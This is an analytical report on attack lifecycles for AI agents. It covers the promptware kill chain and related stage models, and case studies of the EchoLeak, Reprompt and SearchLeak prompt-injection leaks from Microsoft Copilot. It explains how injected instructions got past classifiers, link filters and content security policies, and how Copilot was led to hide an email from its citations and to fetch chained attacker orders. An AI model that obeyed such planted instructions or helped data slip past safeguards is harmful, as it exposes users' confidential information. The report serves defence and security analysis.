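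NVIDIA has since put more weight on controls outside the model too. Its *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, from August 2026, distinguishes measures that influence what an agent tries to do from those that limit what it can do, and gives final authority only to the second kind. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July, likewise ranks access control and isolation above instructions to the model. Unlike AARM, the August post calls for checking every file, process and network request as well as every tool call.

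### Attacks that wait

A hostile document may sit in a database for months before anyone asks a question that retrieves it. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues build their lifecycle around this delay in *Agents of Chaos* (November 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents. Their six stages are insertion; exposure and selection; interpretation and planning; activation and action; persistence and propagation; and detection, containment and recovery. (*Agents of Chaos* is also the title of a February 2026 study in which researchers attacked agents in a live laboratory.)

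Insertion is the placing of hostile content, and activation is the moment it causes the agent to do something. The two may happen in different parts of a system and during different users' sessions. The three models divide NVIDIA's forum attack as follows:

| Event | NVIDIA | AARM | *Agents of Chaos* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker studies the system | Recon | – | – |
| Post enters the database | Poison | Injection | Insertion |
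| Search returns the post | Hijack | Injection | Exposure and selection |
| Model follows the instructions | Hijack | Hijacking | Interpretation and planning |
| Browser sends the documents out | Impact | Impact | Activation and action |
| Post stays in the database | Persist | – | Persistence and propagation |
| Staff find and delete the post | – | – | Detection, containment and recovery |

Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 98 sources and counted 284 distinct attacks. Of the 34 that poisoned a memory or a retrieval database, 31 took effect when the agent later recalled or retrieved the content. All 19 attacks that used a backdoor waited for a trigger. In 33 attacks, the attacker put hostile text in a tool's description, and it took effect only when an agent selected or used the tool. These figures show that delay occurs in several kinds of attack, but not how common delayed attacks are in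 practice, because they reflect what researchers chose to publish. They also partly follow from the definitions, since a backdoor here means something that a trigger activates.

Delayed attacks are harder to test for. A company might give a document to its assistant, see nothing unusual and approve it, even though the document contains hidden instructions that take effect only when the assistant has certain tools or data. Some tools are also harmless during inspection but change after a company adopts them. Truong-Le and colleagues conclude that testers must follow content through later sessions instead of checking only one exchange.

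The wait also gives defenders time to remove the content before it does harm, but they may have little to detect. A stored forum post does nothing until the system retrieves it, so defenders have to search the database or block the effects later. The backdoors in Lockheed's cases, by contrast, would have contacted an outside server, which network monitoring might have noticed.

Ending with recovery draws attention to work that the other two models leave out. After the forum attack, staff would need to delete the post, find every answer that had used it, tell the people whose documents had leaked and replace any passwords in them. Of the 452 safeguards in the survey, only 14 repair a compromised system and two support recovery after an incident. Prevention and detection make up nearly 86% of the total, though the exact split is uncertain because the two people who classified the safeguards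 agreed on the type only 69% of the time.

The drawback of this choice is that the last stage describes what the defender does, while the attacker's theft doesn't depend on recovery. Detection and containment can also happen much earlier, so putting them last could suggest that defenders should wait. The threat model also combines the agent's action and the loss of data in one stage, whereas NVIDIA's separate impact stage makes it clear that the browser can still block a theft after the AI model has followed the attacker's instructions.

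## The promptware kill chain and its seven stages

Promptware is the framework's term for prompts that act as malware inside an application built on a language model. The promptware kill chain begins when hostile text reaches the model, while the stage models from NVIDIA, Errico, and Truong-Le and colleagues all begin before the assistant has read anything hostile.

Brodt and colleagues published the first version of the promptware kill chain on 14 January 2026 with five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. In their revision of 10 February, they added reconnaissance as the third stage and command and control as the fifth.

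### Where the stages came from

The word "promptware" dates from 2024. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) pointed out in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* that a user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get forbidden information gains little, because the same information is usually on the web. They argued that a jailbreak becomes a security problem when software uses the model's output to decide what to do next.

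They tested this on two applications they had built themselves. One was an assistant that broke each job into steps and used the model's answers to move between them. An attacker who knew how the steps fitted together could send it into an endless loop, running up charges for model calls. The other was a shopping chatbot. The attacker didn't know how it worked, so the hostile input made the model go through six steps: drop its restrictions, work out what kind of application it was running in, list what was valuable there, list the harmful things it could do, choose one and carry it out. The chatbot changed tables in the shop's database, which could have given the attacker a discount.

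The kill chain took two ideas from this work. The 2024 definition of promptware included a jailbreak, which became the chain's second stage. The research inside the shopping chatbot corresponds to reconnaissance, a stage in the seven-stage version that the five-stage version had left out.

Adding two stages made the chain harder to complete. The January version of the paper reported that several attacks had already completed it. None of the 36 attacks reviewed in the revised version does, and the longest cover five of the seven stages.

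### Initial access and privilege escalation

Initial access starts when hostile content enters the model's context window, and it ends almost immediately. An attacker can put instructions in text, or hide them in an image or audio file if the model accepts those formats. Every promptware attack includes this stage because promptware works through the model.

Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection as only this first step. They have no separate stage for the attacker's earlier work, such as studying the product and planting the text, whereas Lockheed Martin gave preparation and delivery three stages and NVIDIA gave them two. In an article for the website Lawfare, they describe the instructions as sitting inside "material incorporated into the AI's learning". This is misleading because the model only reads the text at this point and doesn't learn from it.

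In computer security, privilege escalation traditionally means that an intruder with an ordinary user account gains administrator rights, which the operating system had withheld. Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking, which they compare to that change of account. But a jailbreak doesn't alter what the surrounding software allows. If an assistant has no access to the payroll records, persuading the model to ignore its rules won't open them. "Privilege" here means how readily the model will use the powers it already has. The comparison works best for an agent that can run any command on a computer, because the model's refusal may be the only obstacle.

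The privilege escalation stage starts when the model processes a request that it would normally refuse, and it ends when the model complies. Attackers have used role-play, disguised wording, and character strings that an automated search found to weaken a model's refusals. Another method is delayed tool invocation, in which the attacker injects an instruction to act only after the user's next ordinary reply, so that the action appears to follow from something the user said.

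An attacker can skip privilege escalation if the request looks like normal work. McHugh therefore lets analysts record this part of an attack in four ways: a bypass of refusals, abuse of existing permissions, both, or neither. He classes *EchoLeak*, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, mainly as abuse of permissions. Cases like this are behind the dispute over whether jailbreaking should be a stage at all.

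### Reconnaissance from inside

Reconnaissance is the third stage of the promptware chain, and the attacker's prompt gets the victim's assistant to do it. The assistant searches its context window and tools to find out what it can reach, such as connected services and files, and the attack uses the results to choose a target. In Lockheed's chain, reconnaissance comes first and the intruder does it.

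This arrangement is useful to an attacker who can't see inside the target. A company's assistant may be connected to systems that no outsider knows about, and an attacker who sends one email may get no reply to learn from. Instructions that tell the model to examine its surroundings first could work unchanged in many companies. They depend on the model's ability to reason about those surroundings, so a more capable model would do the attacker's research better, if it obeyed.

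Brodt and colleagues say that this stage happens after initial access and jailbreaking have succeeded. Initial access is clearly necessary, but a jailbreak may not be, because many assistants readily explain which tools they have so that users know.

*ChainWatch* (2026) describes a system for detecting attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. The paper adds two stages before injection to the promptware model. In reconnaissance, the attacker requests the list of tools and quickly samples them. In trust building, the attacker makes only harmless requests for a while so that the system's record of normal behaviour looks clean.

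The two accounts of reconnaissance describe different activities, and one attack could include both. An attacker might learn from public documentation that an assistant can search email, then use an injected prompt to find out which mailboxes it can open. An attacker could also skip the second step by studying a commercial product from their own account. Brodt and colleagues' two main examples, an email worm and a hostile calendar invitation, included no reconnaissance by the prompt.

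### Two kinds of persistence

Persistence means that hostile instructions survive beyond one response or session. Brodt and colleagues distinguish persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that doesn't.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the hostile text stays in something the assistant may search later, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a company database, as NVIDIA's forum post did. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in the assistant's own long-term memory, which the software loads into every new conversation, so the instructions will be in the context window whatever the user asks about. The paper calls this kind guaranteed, which is true of the loading, but the model might still ignore the instructions.

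The practical difference depends on how much someone uses the assistant. Suppose a hostile email has a 5% chance of being among the messages the assistant fetches for any one question, and that the questions are independent. After 20 questions, the chance that the assistant has read it at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and after 100 questions it is more than 99%. A poisoned memory would have entered the window in the first new conversation. For a heavy user the email is therefore nearly as reliable in the end, though the attacker can't choose the moment.

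The revised paper also counts instructions that stay in a code repository, where a coding assistant reads them whenever it works on the project, and instructions that last for a single session. A session is short for malware, but it gives an attacker time to send several rounds of commands.

The two main kinds of persistence also take the attacker different amounts of effort. To poison a memory, the attacker has to get text into the context window and then get the assistant to save it. A hostile email persists without either step because the mailbox keeps messages by default. Like the forum post, it persists before the assistant reads it, so the third of the original five stages comes before the first. McHugh avoids this problem by recording separately how the text got in and whether it stays. A hostile configuration file, for example, enters when someone writes it and takes effect when a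 coding assistant reads it later.

As a result, almost any attack by email counts as persistent, whether or not the attacker intended it to be. A theft that works the first time doesn't need persistence. Persistence lasts until someone deletes the text, which the user can do only if they know it is there. The Lawfare article therefore exaggerates when it says that persistent promptware compromises an application "for good".

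### Command and control

A hostile prompt normally has a fixed purpose, but the command and control stage lets the attacker change its instructions later. This stage needs persistence, so that the assistant keeps following the original instructions, and a source that the attacker can edit and the assistant can fetch, such as a web page. The stage starts when the assistant first fetches new instructions from that source. It ends when someone removes the stored instructions, the session closes, or the assistant loses access to the source.

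This resembles the backdoors in Lockheed's cases, which also contacted a server for instructions. But the assistant fetches its instructions with the same browsing tool it uses for everything else. If the vendor runs that tool on its own servers, the request may never cross the victim's network, in which case the victim's monitoring wouldn't detect it.

Brodt and colleagues say that the command and control stage is "not strictly required", and only two of the 36 attacks in their revised paper include it as they define it. One attack on ChatGPT in October 2024 kept its instructions in the product's memory, and the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 kept its channel open for a session. The two attacks show that the stage is possible, but they are weak evidence of whether criminals will bother with it, especially when a single visit to a mailbox could give them what they want.

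The January version of the paper had already mentioned remote control in one attack on ChatGPT but did not make it a separate stage. Separating it makes sense because the defender can close the channel by removing either the persistent instructions or the source.

### Lateral movement

Lateral movement is spread from the first compromised point to other agents, applications or users. It starts when the attack reaches past the place where it got in. It has no natural end, since each new victim can pass it on. Brodt and colleagues divide it by mechanism:

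- **Self-replication:** the assistant copies the hostile text into what it sends out, so that other people's assistants read it. One injection can then affect many users.
- **Use of permissions:** an assistant with control over several applications gets its orders in one of them and acts in another.
- **Pipelines:** the hostile text travels through software that automatically passes content from one system to the next.

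The revision adds movement through code repositories and through the supply chain of software components.

AgentFlayer, an August 2025 demonstration against the AI code editor Cursor, shows how an attack can pass through several systems. An outsider sends a company a support ticket containing hidden instructions. The company's software copies the ticket from the customer support system into Jira, where developers track their work, without removing the instructions. A developer then asks Cursor to summarise the open tickets. The instructions describe the login secrets to look for indirectly, which gets past the model's refusals. Cursor searches the project and the developer's own files, and sends what it finds to the attacker in a web request. An approval prompt could still have stopped this, but the developer had turned on a setting that lets Cursor run tools without asking.

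The paper's first version places lateral movement at two different points in this attack. In the definition of the pipeline mechanism, the movement is the ticket's transfer from the support system to the developer's editor, before the model reads anything. In the stage-by-stage account, it is Cursor's search of files outside the ticket system, after the model has read the ticket. Both are reasonable uses of the term, but an analyst who wants to know which control failed needs to choose one.

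The permissions mechanism raises a similar question. In the calendar attack, an instruction in an invitation led Google's assistant to open Zoom. Brodt and colleagues count this as movement from one application to another. A traditional analyst might disagree, because the same compromised assistant was using another of its tools and the attacker had not compromised Zoom itself. A company that adopted the broader definition would look closely at which applications its assistant can control, which is worthwhile under either definition.

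Data theft does not require lateral movement to other systems if the compromised assistant can already read the target data, such as a contract, and send it out.

### Actions on objective

The last stage is the harm. It starts when the assistant does what the attacker wanted, and in a theft it ends when the data reaches the attacker. This stage can't be skipped either, because an attack that never reaches it has failed.

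Early attacks of this kind mostly produced forbidden or embarrassing answers. In late 2023, a user got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a vehicle for one dollar, though the dealership lost nothing. Brodt and colleagues say the outcomes have grown worse as applications have gained capabilities, and that attackers can now steal data, send phishing messages from the victim's account, control household devices, cause financial losses and run their own code.

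The paper gives three factors that limit the damage, none of which depends on how easily an attacker can fool the model. Tool access determines which systems the assistant can affect. Permission scope determines how much it can do in each, so an agent that can only look up prices can't transfer money. Automation determines how likely the damage is, since a person who has to approve each payment might notice a strange one.

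The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes a similar way to judge the worst case, which is to consider what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. This is simpler than following an attack through seven stages, and it may be enough for a company deciding whether to connect an assistant to its payment system. However, it doesn't show where an attack in progress could be interrupted.

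### Which stages need which

The numbering suggests that each stage leads to the next, but the definitions imply something looser:

```
Initial access ──┬──> Actions on objective
                 │
                 ├──> Privilege escalation ··> Reconnaissance
                 │
                 ├──> Lateral movement
                 │
                 └──> Persistence ──> Command and control

^

│
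                                A source the assistant fetches
```

A solid arrow means that the stage it points to depends on the stage or source it comes from. The dotted arrow shows the order Brodt and colleagues give, although reconnaissance can happen without a jailbreak. The arrow from initial access to persistence is correct for a poisoned memory, but it should be reversed for an email in a mailbox. Similarly, a ticket moves through a pipeline before initial access.

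Only initial access and actions on objective appear in every successful attack. HashJack, an attack on AI browsers that the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated in 2025, went directly from the first to the second. The attacker adds instructions to the end of a link to a legitimate website, after the # sign, where ordinary links often name a section of the page. The website is unchanged, so checking its reputation doesn't help. The browser passes the full address to its assistant, which follows the instructions. Cato's scenarios included false medical advice and fake support numbers. In browsers that could act for the user, the assistant could also send the user's data to the attacker.

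The browser failed to keep text from the URL out of the context window, the model failed to ignore it, and nothing blocked the outgoing data. Microsoft and Perplexity had reportedly fixed the flaw in their browsers by early December 2025, according to IT Brew's *HashJack demo hides malicious instructions in URL* (2025). Brodt and colleagues record two stages for the attack. It stored nothing in a memory or database and received no further instructions.

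A three-stage theft consists of initial access, one other stage and actions on objective. In NVIDIA's hypothetical forum attack, the middle stage is retrieval-dependent persistence, if the model follows the post without a jailbreak. In an attack through a link, it could be privilege escalation, if the attacker needs a jailbreak to overcome the model's refusal. Of the 36 attacks in the revised paper, 14 used only two or three stages.

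As with Lockheed's chain, a defence at a stage the attack skips won't stop it. A company that prevented all changes to its assistant's memory would have blocked one kind of persistence and the command channels that rely on it, but HashJack would still have worked.

Brodt and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that the chain is not a rigid taxonomy, that it may not capture every attack, and that its boundaries aren't always sharp. Damianakis and Psounis compared the chain with their own catalogue of injection techniques and found matches mainly in the first two stages. They put persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective outside the catalogue because the first two concern an attack's life cycle and the third is a goal. The chain is therefore not much help in classifying the wording of attacks, but it can show that two attacks with similar wording differ in whether they persist.

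### The argument for calling it malware

Brodt and colleagues want security teams to stop treating prompt injection as a single flaw, and they use the word "malware" to help make that case. They compare prompt injection with three older attacks: SQL injection, script injection (in which the attacker's text runs in a visitor's browser) and command injection (in which it runs on the computer behind an application). Each name describes how the attacker's code gets in, but not what it does next.

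An injected script can do serious damage. The paper cites the Samy worm, a script that copied itself from one MySpace profile to another in 2005; the British Airways breach, in which a script on the airline's website copied customers' card details; and the theft of $120 million in cryptocurrency from users of BadgerDAO, after a malicious script was added to its website. Samy is called a worm because of how it behaved, and script injection was only its way in. The paper likewise distinguishes prompt injection, which is the way in, from promptware, which then operates inside the application.

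Analysts can classify promptware by what it does, as they do with other malware. Promptware that collects private data is an infostealer, and promptware that turns on a camera is spyware. Cohen and colleagues have also called promptware polymorphic, a term for malware that changes its form, because an attacker can combine many jailbreaks with many commands.

The definition excludes ordinary software exploits. If an attacker breaks into an AI product through a bug in its code, the model has no part in the break-in, so the attack isn't promptware. The same rule applies to the individual steps of an attack. In one demonstration against Anthropic's Claude, an injected prompt got the assistant to run conventional malware on the computer it was controlling, and the malware then provided the remote control. Brodt and colleagues count the prompt as the way in, but don't count the malware's persistence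 or command channel as stages of promptware.

They don't always keep to this boundary. Their examples of financial harm include AiXBT, an AI agent that traded cryptocurrency and lost about 55 ether, then worth roughly $105,000, in early 2025. The attacker had gained access to the operator's dashboard for the agent and queued commands there. The agent carried out hostile instructions, but the failure was in the dashboard's security, and a model immune to prompt injection might have made the same payment.

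Two objections to the word "promptware" are stronger than a doubtful example. A conventional malicious program does what its code specifies, whereas an injected prompt works only if the model follows it. For this reason, McHugh recommends recording a range of success rates for each attack instead of marking it as working or not. The word may also encourage companies to look for a product that detects and removes the threat. The NCSC's term "confusable deputy" instead directs attention to what the assistant is allowed to do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

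In practice the two views lead to similar advice, because Brodt and colleagues also assume that some injections will succeed and want to limit what follows. The views differ mostly in which attacks they emphasize. The deputy model explains why an assistant would hand over a file, but it explains little about instructions that stay in a memory, collect new orders or copy themselves into other people's mailboxes, which are well described as malware.

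The paper's January title said that prompt injections had evolved into "a Multi-Step Malware", and the February title softened this to "a Multistep Malware Delivery Mechanism". The later wording suits an attack that installs a conventional program, but it suits HashJack less well, because HashJack delivers no program and leaves nothing on the victim's side to find or remove.

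## Three leaks from Microsoft Copilot, 2025 to 2026

NVIDIA's forum attack was hypothetical, and a content security policy would have stopped it at the last stage. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security built a similar attack that worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which already had such a policy. The company named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. In 2026 another security company, Varonis, published two more attacks, Reprompt and SearchLeak, on Copilot products. Microsoft has fixed all three. Because they targeted one company's products within about 18 months, they may show how fixing one attack affects the next.

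### EchoLeak: the attacker and the victim

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using whatever each employee can open, including their mailbox, their Teams chats and the company's shared files. Outsiders can't use it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that they didn't need to, because Copilot also reads email from strangers. (Ravia heads the research team that found the flaw, which now belongs to Cato Networks.)

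The attacker in this threat model can email the victim but has no other access to the company, and wants confidential information from its files or messages. The *EchoLeak* case study, by two researchers at George Washington University, also assumes that the email reaches the inbox. This is reasonable, since the email has no malicious attachment for a mail filter to find.

The attack works without the victim opening the email, as long as they later ask Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieves the email as relevant. An email about one subject would come up for only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many subjects that employees commonly ask about. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it fetched the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate.

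The attack therefore counts as zero-click, whereas a one-click attack needs the victim to follow a link. An employee who never used Copilot would have been safe. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, gives a slightly different account, in which Copilot scans emails in the background. In both technical accounts, the victim's question triggers the attack.

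### Four safeguards and how each failed

Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections in incoming content and block them before the main model reads them. The researchers got past it by writing the email as though its instructions were for the human recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia argues that such emails are inherently hard to detect, and that developers have too few good examples of real injections to train on. A stricter classifier might have caught this email, but it would probably also have blocked some genuine ones, since office emails often contain requests.

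The model then followed the instructions, but the researchers still had to get the data out. They had Copilot put it in the address of a link in its answer, so that anyone who clicked would send the data to their server. Microsoft had anticipated this, and its software removed links to outside websites before the user saw an answer.

Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, but through an ordinary programming oversight the filter recognised only the usual one. This gave the researchers a one-click attack, meaning that the victim still had to click the link.

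Using a picture instead of a link removed the need for a click, because a browser fetches a picture as soon as it displays a page. The filter had the same gap for pictures as for links. But Microsoft's third safeguard, the content security policy, listed the servers from which the browser could load pictures. The researchers' server wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

The policy had worked, but its list had nearly 30 entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services, and some covered whole families of addresses. The researchers looked for a listed service that would forward a request to another address. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found one in Teams that would fetch content from any address included in the request, without the victim doing anything.

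The browser requested an image from Teams, which the content security policy allowed. Teams then contacted the researchers' server, with the stolen data in the address. A content security policy controls which servers the browser contacts but not what those servers do next. Teams was itself a confused deputy because it was on the policy's list of allowed servers and used that position on behalf of an outsider.

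The trusted service was really a gap in the third safeguard. Ravia's own list of four ends instead with Copilot's citations of the documents behind an answer. A citation might have led the victim to the strange email, but the email contained an instruction not to mention it, which Copilot followed. According to the case study, the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or picture.

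Only the first and last of these failures depended on how language models work. The other two were conventional web software flaws that programmers could fix completely. The NCSC's warning that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated therefore applies to only part of EchoLeak.

### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia calls the central trick an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context window without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company contained instructions for Copilot to look for the most sensitive information in its context.

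Copilot had the victim's permission to read everything it read, and no access rule failed, so Fortune's description of a scope violation as a model going beyond the data it is authorised to handle doesn't quite fit. Microsoft lacked a rule that text from outside shouldn't direct the use of data from inside. The NCSC's advice, to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, would have supplied one.

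Willison (2025) objected that the pattern isn't new and doesn't need its own name. By his count, researchers had already found similar leaks in a dozen products, all because a model can't account for where each piece of text came from. Ravia defends the name by arguing that "buffer overflow" describes a broad family of memory errors, and programmers needed the narrower idea of a stack overflow to develop a specific defence against it.

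Willison is right that the mechanism was familiar. The name could still be useful if it leads defenders to check which data an instruction refers to, rather than whether the text looks like an attack. Aim has a commercial interest in this argument because it developed a product that checks for scope violations.

Ravia says the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context window, which includes the conversation so far, the documents Copilot has fetched and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name. This is less than everything the victim could open. The victim's questions would largely have determined what could be stolen, so someone discussing an acquisition might have lost far more than someone asking about holiday rules.

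### From report to disclosure

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The later steps were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim reports a working attack to Microsoft |
| April 2025 | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
| May 2025 | Microsoft finds further problems connected to the flaw and, according to the case study, completes the fix |
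| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft publishes its advisory and Aim publishes its research |

Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side" for a flaw like this. He thought it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new type of problem to them. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The score is based on a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much confidentiality is lost. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, also lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect an easy attack that needed no action from the victim and could cause a serious loss of confidential data. Microsoft's is higher because the company judged that the damage reached beyond the flawed component and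 that the attacker could also tamper with some data.

Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw "before our customers were impacted" and that customers didn't need to do anything. It also said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim knew of no victims either. Microsoft runs the servers and is in the best position to know, but outsiders can't check its conclusion, and Aim had designed the attack so that victims would have nothing to report.

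Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, one repair protected every customer at once, whereas in Lockheed's cases each company had to install Adobe's patch itself. But Copilot customers could do nothing until Microsoft made the repair. Ravia believes that no setting a company's administrators could have changed would have prevented the attack. According to the case study, Microsoft has since added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations, and it now strips the overlooked kind of link, along with embedded pictures, from incoming outside content.

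### EchoLeak as promptware

Brodt and colleagues record EchoLeak as a four-stage attack. The safeguards fit their stages as follows:

| Promptware stage | What happened in EchoLeak | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Retrieval brought the email into the context window | Injection classifier |
| Privilege escalation | Copilot processed outside email together with internal data | – |
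| Reconnaissance | Absent | – |
| Persistence | The email stayed in the mailbox until a question retrieved it | – |
| Command and control | Absent | – |
| Lateral movement | Absent | – |
| Actions on objective | The data left in a request for a picture | Link filter, content security policy |

The second row is the most awkward because privilege escalation in this model means jailbreaking. For EchoLeak, Brodt and colleagues list the automatic mixing of retrieved content in that column, but this mixing is a feature of Copilot's design, not something the attacker did to get past the model's refusals. Damianakis and Psounis treat it as a delivery channel.

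If McHugh is right that the attack mainly abused permissions Copilot already had, EchoLeak has only three stages. The case study instead calls the attack a new form of privilege escalation, since an outsider gained an insider's view of the company. That describes the result fairly, but it isn't what privilege escalation means as a promptware stage.

Persistence fits better, although it began before the model had read anything, as it does with any hostile email. Aim's three months of study also came before that point, so they don't count as reconnaissance here.

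The last row contains two safeguards that the attacker had to defeat in turn. A defender using only the seven stages would see one step where Microsoft had built two barriers, or three if Copilot's citations count. Lockheed's final stage had the same weakness. McHugh's scheme is more helpful here because it has a separate entry for the return channel, the route the data takes back to the attacker.

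### Reprompt: one click and a stream of orders

Reprompt attacked Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) says that Microsoft 365 Copilot customers were not affected. According to BeyondMachines, the flaw was reported to Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and patched on 13 January 2026, about four and a half months later.

The attack used a link to a real Microsoft website, so a user who checked the address would have found nothing wrong with it. Some AI products let a web address include a question, which is filled in when the page opens. Copilot Personal also ran the question immediately, as if the user had typed it. Researchers at other companies had already described this feature's risks in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

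The click opened a page in a browser already logged in to Copilot, so the instructions ran with access to the victim's details and past conversations. The session stayed valid after the victim closed the chat. The victim didn't have to type anything, whereas EchoLeak worked only after the user asked Copilot a question.

Varonis researchers extracted data by having Copilot fetch web addresses that contained it. Copilot usually wouldn't fetch an address without a good reason, so the researchers presented the request as part of a harmless puzzle. Copilot also removed sensitive data from addresses, but only on the first request. When the researchers had it repeat a request containing a secret test phrase, it removed the phrase the first time but sent it the second time. Varonis suspects that Microsoft had limited the check to keep the product fast.

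Each page that Copilot fetched from the researchers' server contained the next instruction. In the published example, the server collected the user's name, then the time and the user's location, then what Copilot knew about the user, and finally a summary of their last conversation. An attacker could also use each answer to decide what to ask next. Varonis gives the example of learning a victim's industry and then asking for more sensitive details.

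This made Reprompt harder to detect. Someone who examined the original link would see an odd puzzle and a web address, but not what the attacker meant to steal, because those instructions came later from the server. According to Varonis, security software on the victim's computer would have missed them too. A filter that inspects only what the user submits would also miss them.

Brodt and colleagues divide Reprompt into five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence for one session, command and control (as in the 2024 attack on ChatGPT), and actions on objective. Reprompt shows privilege escalation more clearly than EchoLeak does, because the attack had to overcome Copilot's tendency not to fetch the address.

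They leave reconnaissance blank. If an attacker did tailor each question to the last answer, the attack would include something very like reconnaissance, but the attacker's server would do the reasoning that, in the promptware model, the prompt does. Varonis' example doesn't require such tailoring, because the same questions in the same order would suit any victim.

The attack also fits poorly into the usual division between direct and indirect injection. An outsider wrote the text, as in an indirect injection, but it arrived in the place reserved for the user's own words. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have obeyed the first message, because the surrounding software gave it the user's authority. Better separation might have helped only with the later instructions, which arrived as web pages.

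### SearchLeak: the enterprise version

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft published an advisory for CVE-2026-42824, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes the attack, which Varonis had found in the product's Enterprise Search, a tool that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Enterprise Search is more limited than the ordinary Copilot chat, but its ability to search confidential material is enough for data theft.

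The attack combined three flaws. The first had also made Reprompt possible. A link to a genuine Microsoft address carried text meant as a search query, and Copilot treated the text as instructions. Taler writes that Varonis was surprised that this worked in the enterprise product, which supposedly had extra guardrails.

The instructions had Copilot find an email and put its title into the address of a picture. Microsoft's safeguard marked the finished answer as plain text so that the browser wouldn't load anything from it. But Copilot displays an answer while still writing it, so the browser requested the picture before the safeguard took effect. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

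The content security policy would still have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from an address the user supplies, so the browser contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server. Using a server to make requests on an attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery, and Taler notes that the technique is more than ten years old.

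The published example steals the subject line of one email. That may be enough to do harm, because the subject lines of automated emails sometimes contain login codes. Taler also lists calendar details, salary information and acquisition plans among the data at risk. Copilot can access such data through the permissions it holds on the user's behalf.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classes the flaw as critical, despite a score of only 6.5. It says that nobody had exploited the flaw and that Microsoft had fully mitigated it, with no action needed from customers. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 7.5, the same score it gave EchoLeak.

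Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5, and the database scored EchoLeak at 7.5. Their answers to the scoring questions differ only in that SearchLeak requires a click from the victim, which accounts for the whole difference. Microsoft itself scored EchoLeak at 9.3. The rest of the gap between Microsoft's two scores comes from its other judgements, including that EchoLeak's damage spread beyond the flawed component and SearchLeak's did not, although in both cases a trusted Microsoft service carried the data out. A company that ranked the two flaws by score alone would probably have underestimated SearchLeak.

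### The three attacks compared

| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search |
| Entry | Email from a stranger | Link that filled in and ran a prompt | Link that filled in and ran a prompt |
| Clicks | None, but the victim had to ask Copilot something | One | One |
| Data within reach | Whatever was in the context window | The user's details and past conversations | Emails, meetings and files the user could open |
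| Exit | Picture request, passed on by Teams | Copilot's own web requests | Picture request, passed on by Bing |
| Further orders from the attacker | No | Yes | No |
| Fix | May 2025, after a first attempt in April | 13 January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 |

EchoLeak needed no click, but its email had to be general enough to suit whatever the victim asked. The two attacks that needed a click could specify exactly what to look for, and they ran when the victim clicked instead of whenever retrieval picked the attacker's email. They may work better for an attacker who can persuade one person to follow a Microsoft link, though a zero-click attack is better for reaching many people who ignore links.

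Microsoft's fixes are harder to compare. For EchoLeak, the case study mentions changes to link handling and new options for outside email. Varonis says only that Microsoft patched Reprompt, and Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory doesn't specify which of the three flaws was fixed. Taler explains that the attack needed all three, so fixing any one would have stopped it, but which one Microsoft fixed matters a great deal for future attacks.

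### Whether one repair stopped the next attack

Each fix seems to have stopped the attack it was meant for, but the next attack used the same kind of weakness elsewhere. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data out through an image request that the browser sent to a Microsoft service on the approved list, which then forwarded it. Bing was already on the list that Aim published in June 2025. Anyone who read Aim's report as a warning about listed services that fetch URLs on request, not just about Teams, could have checked Bing a year before Varonis described the problem.

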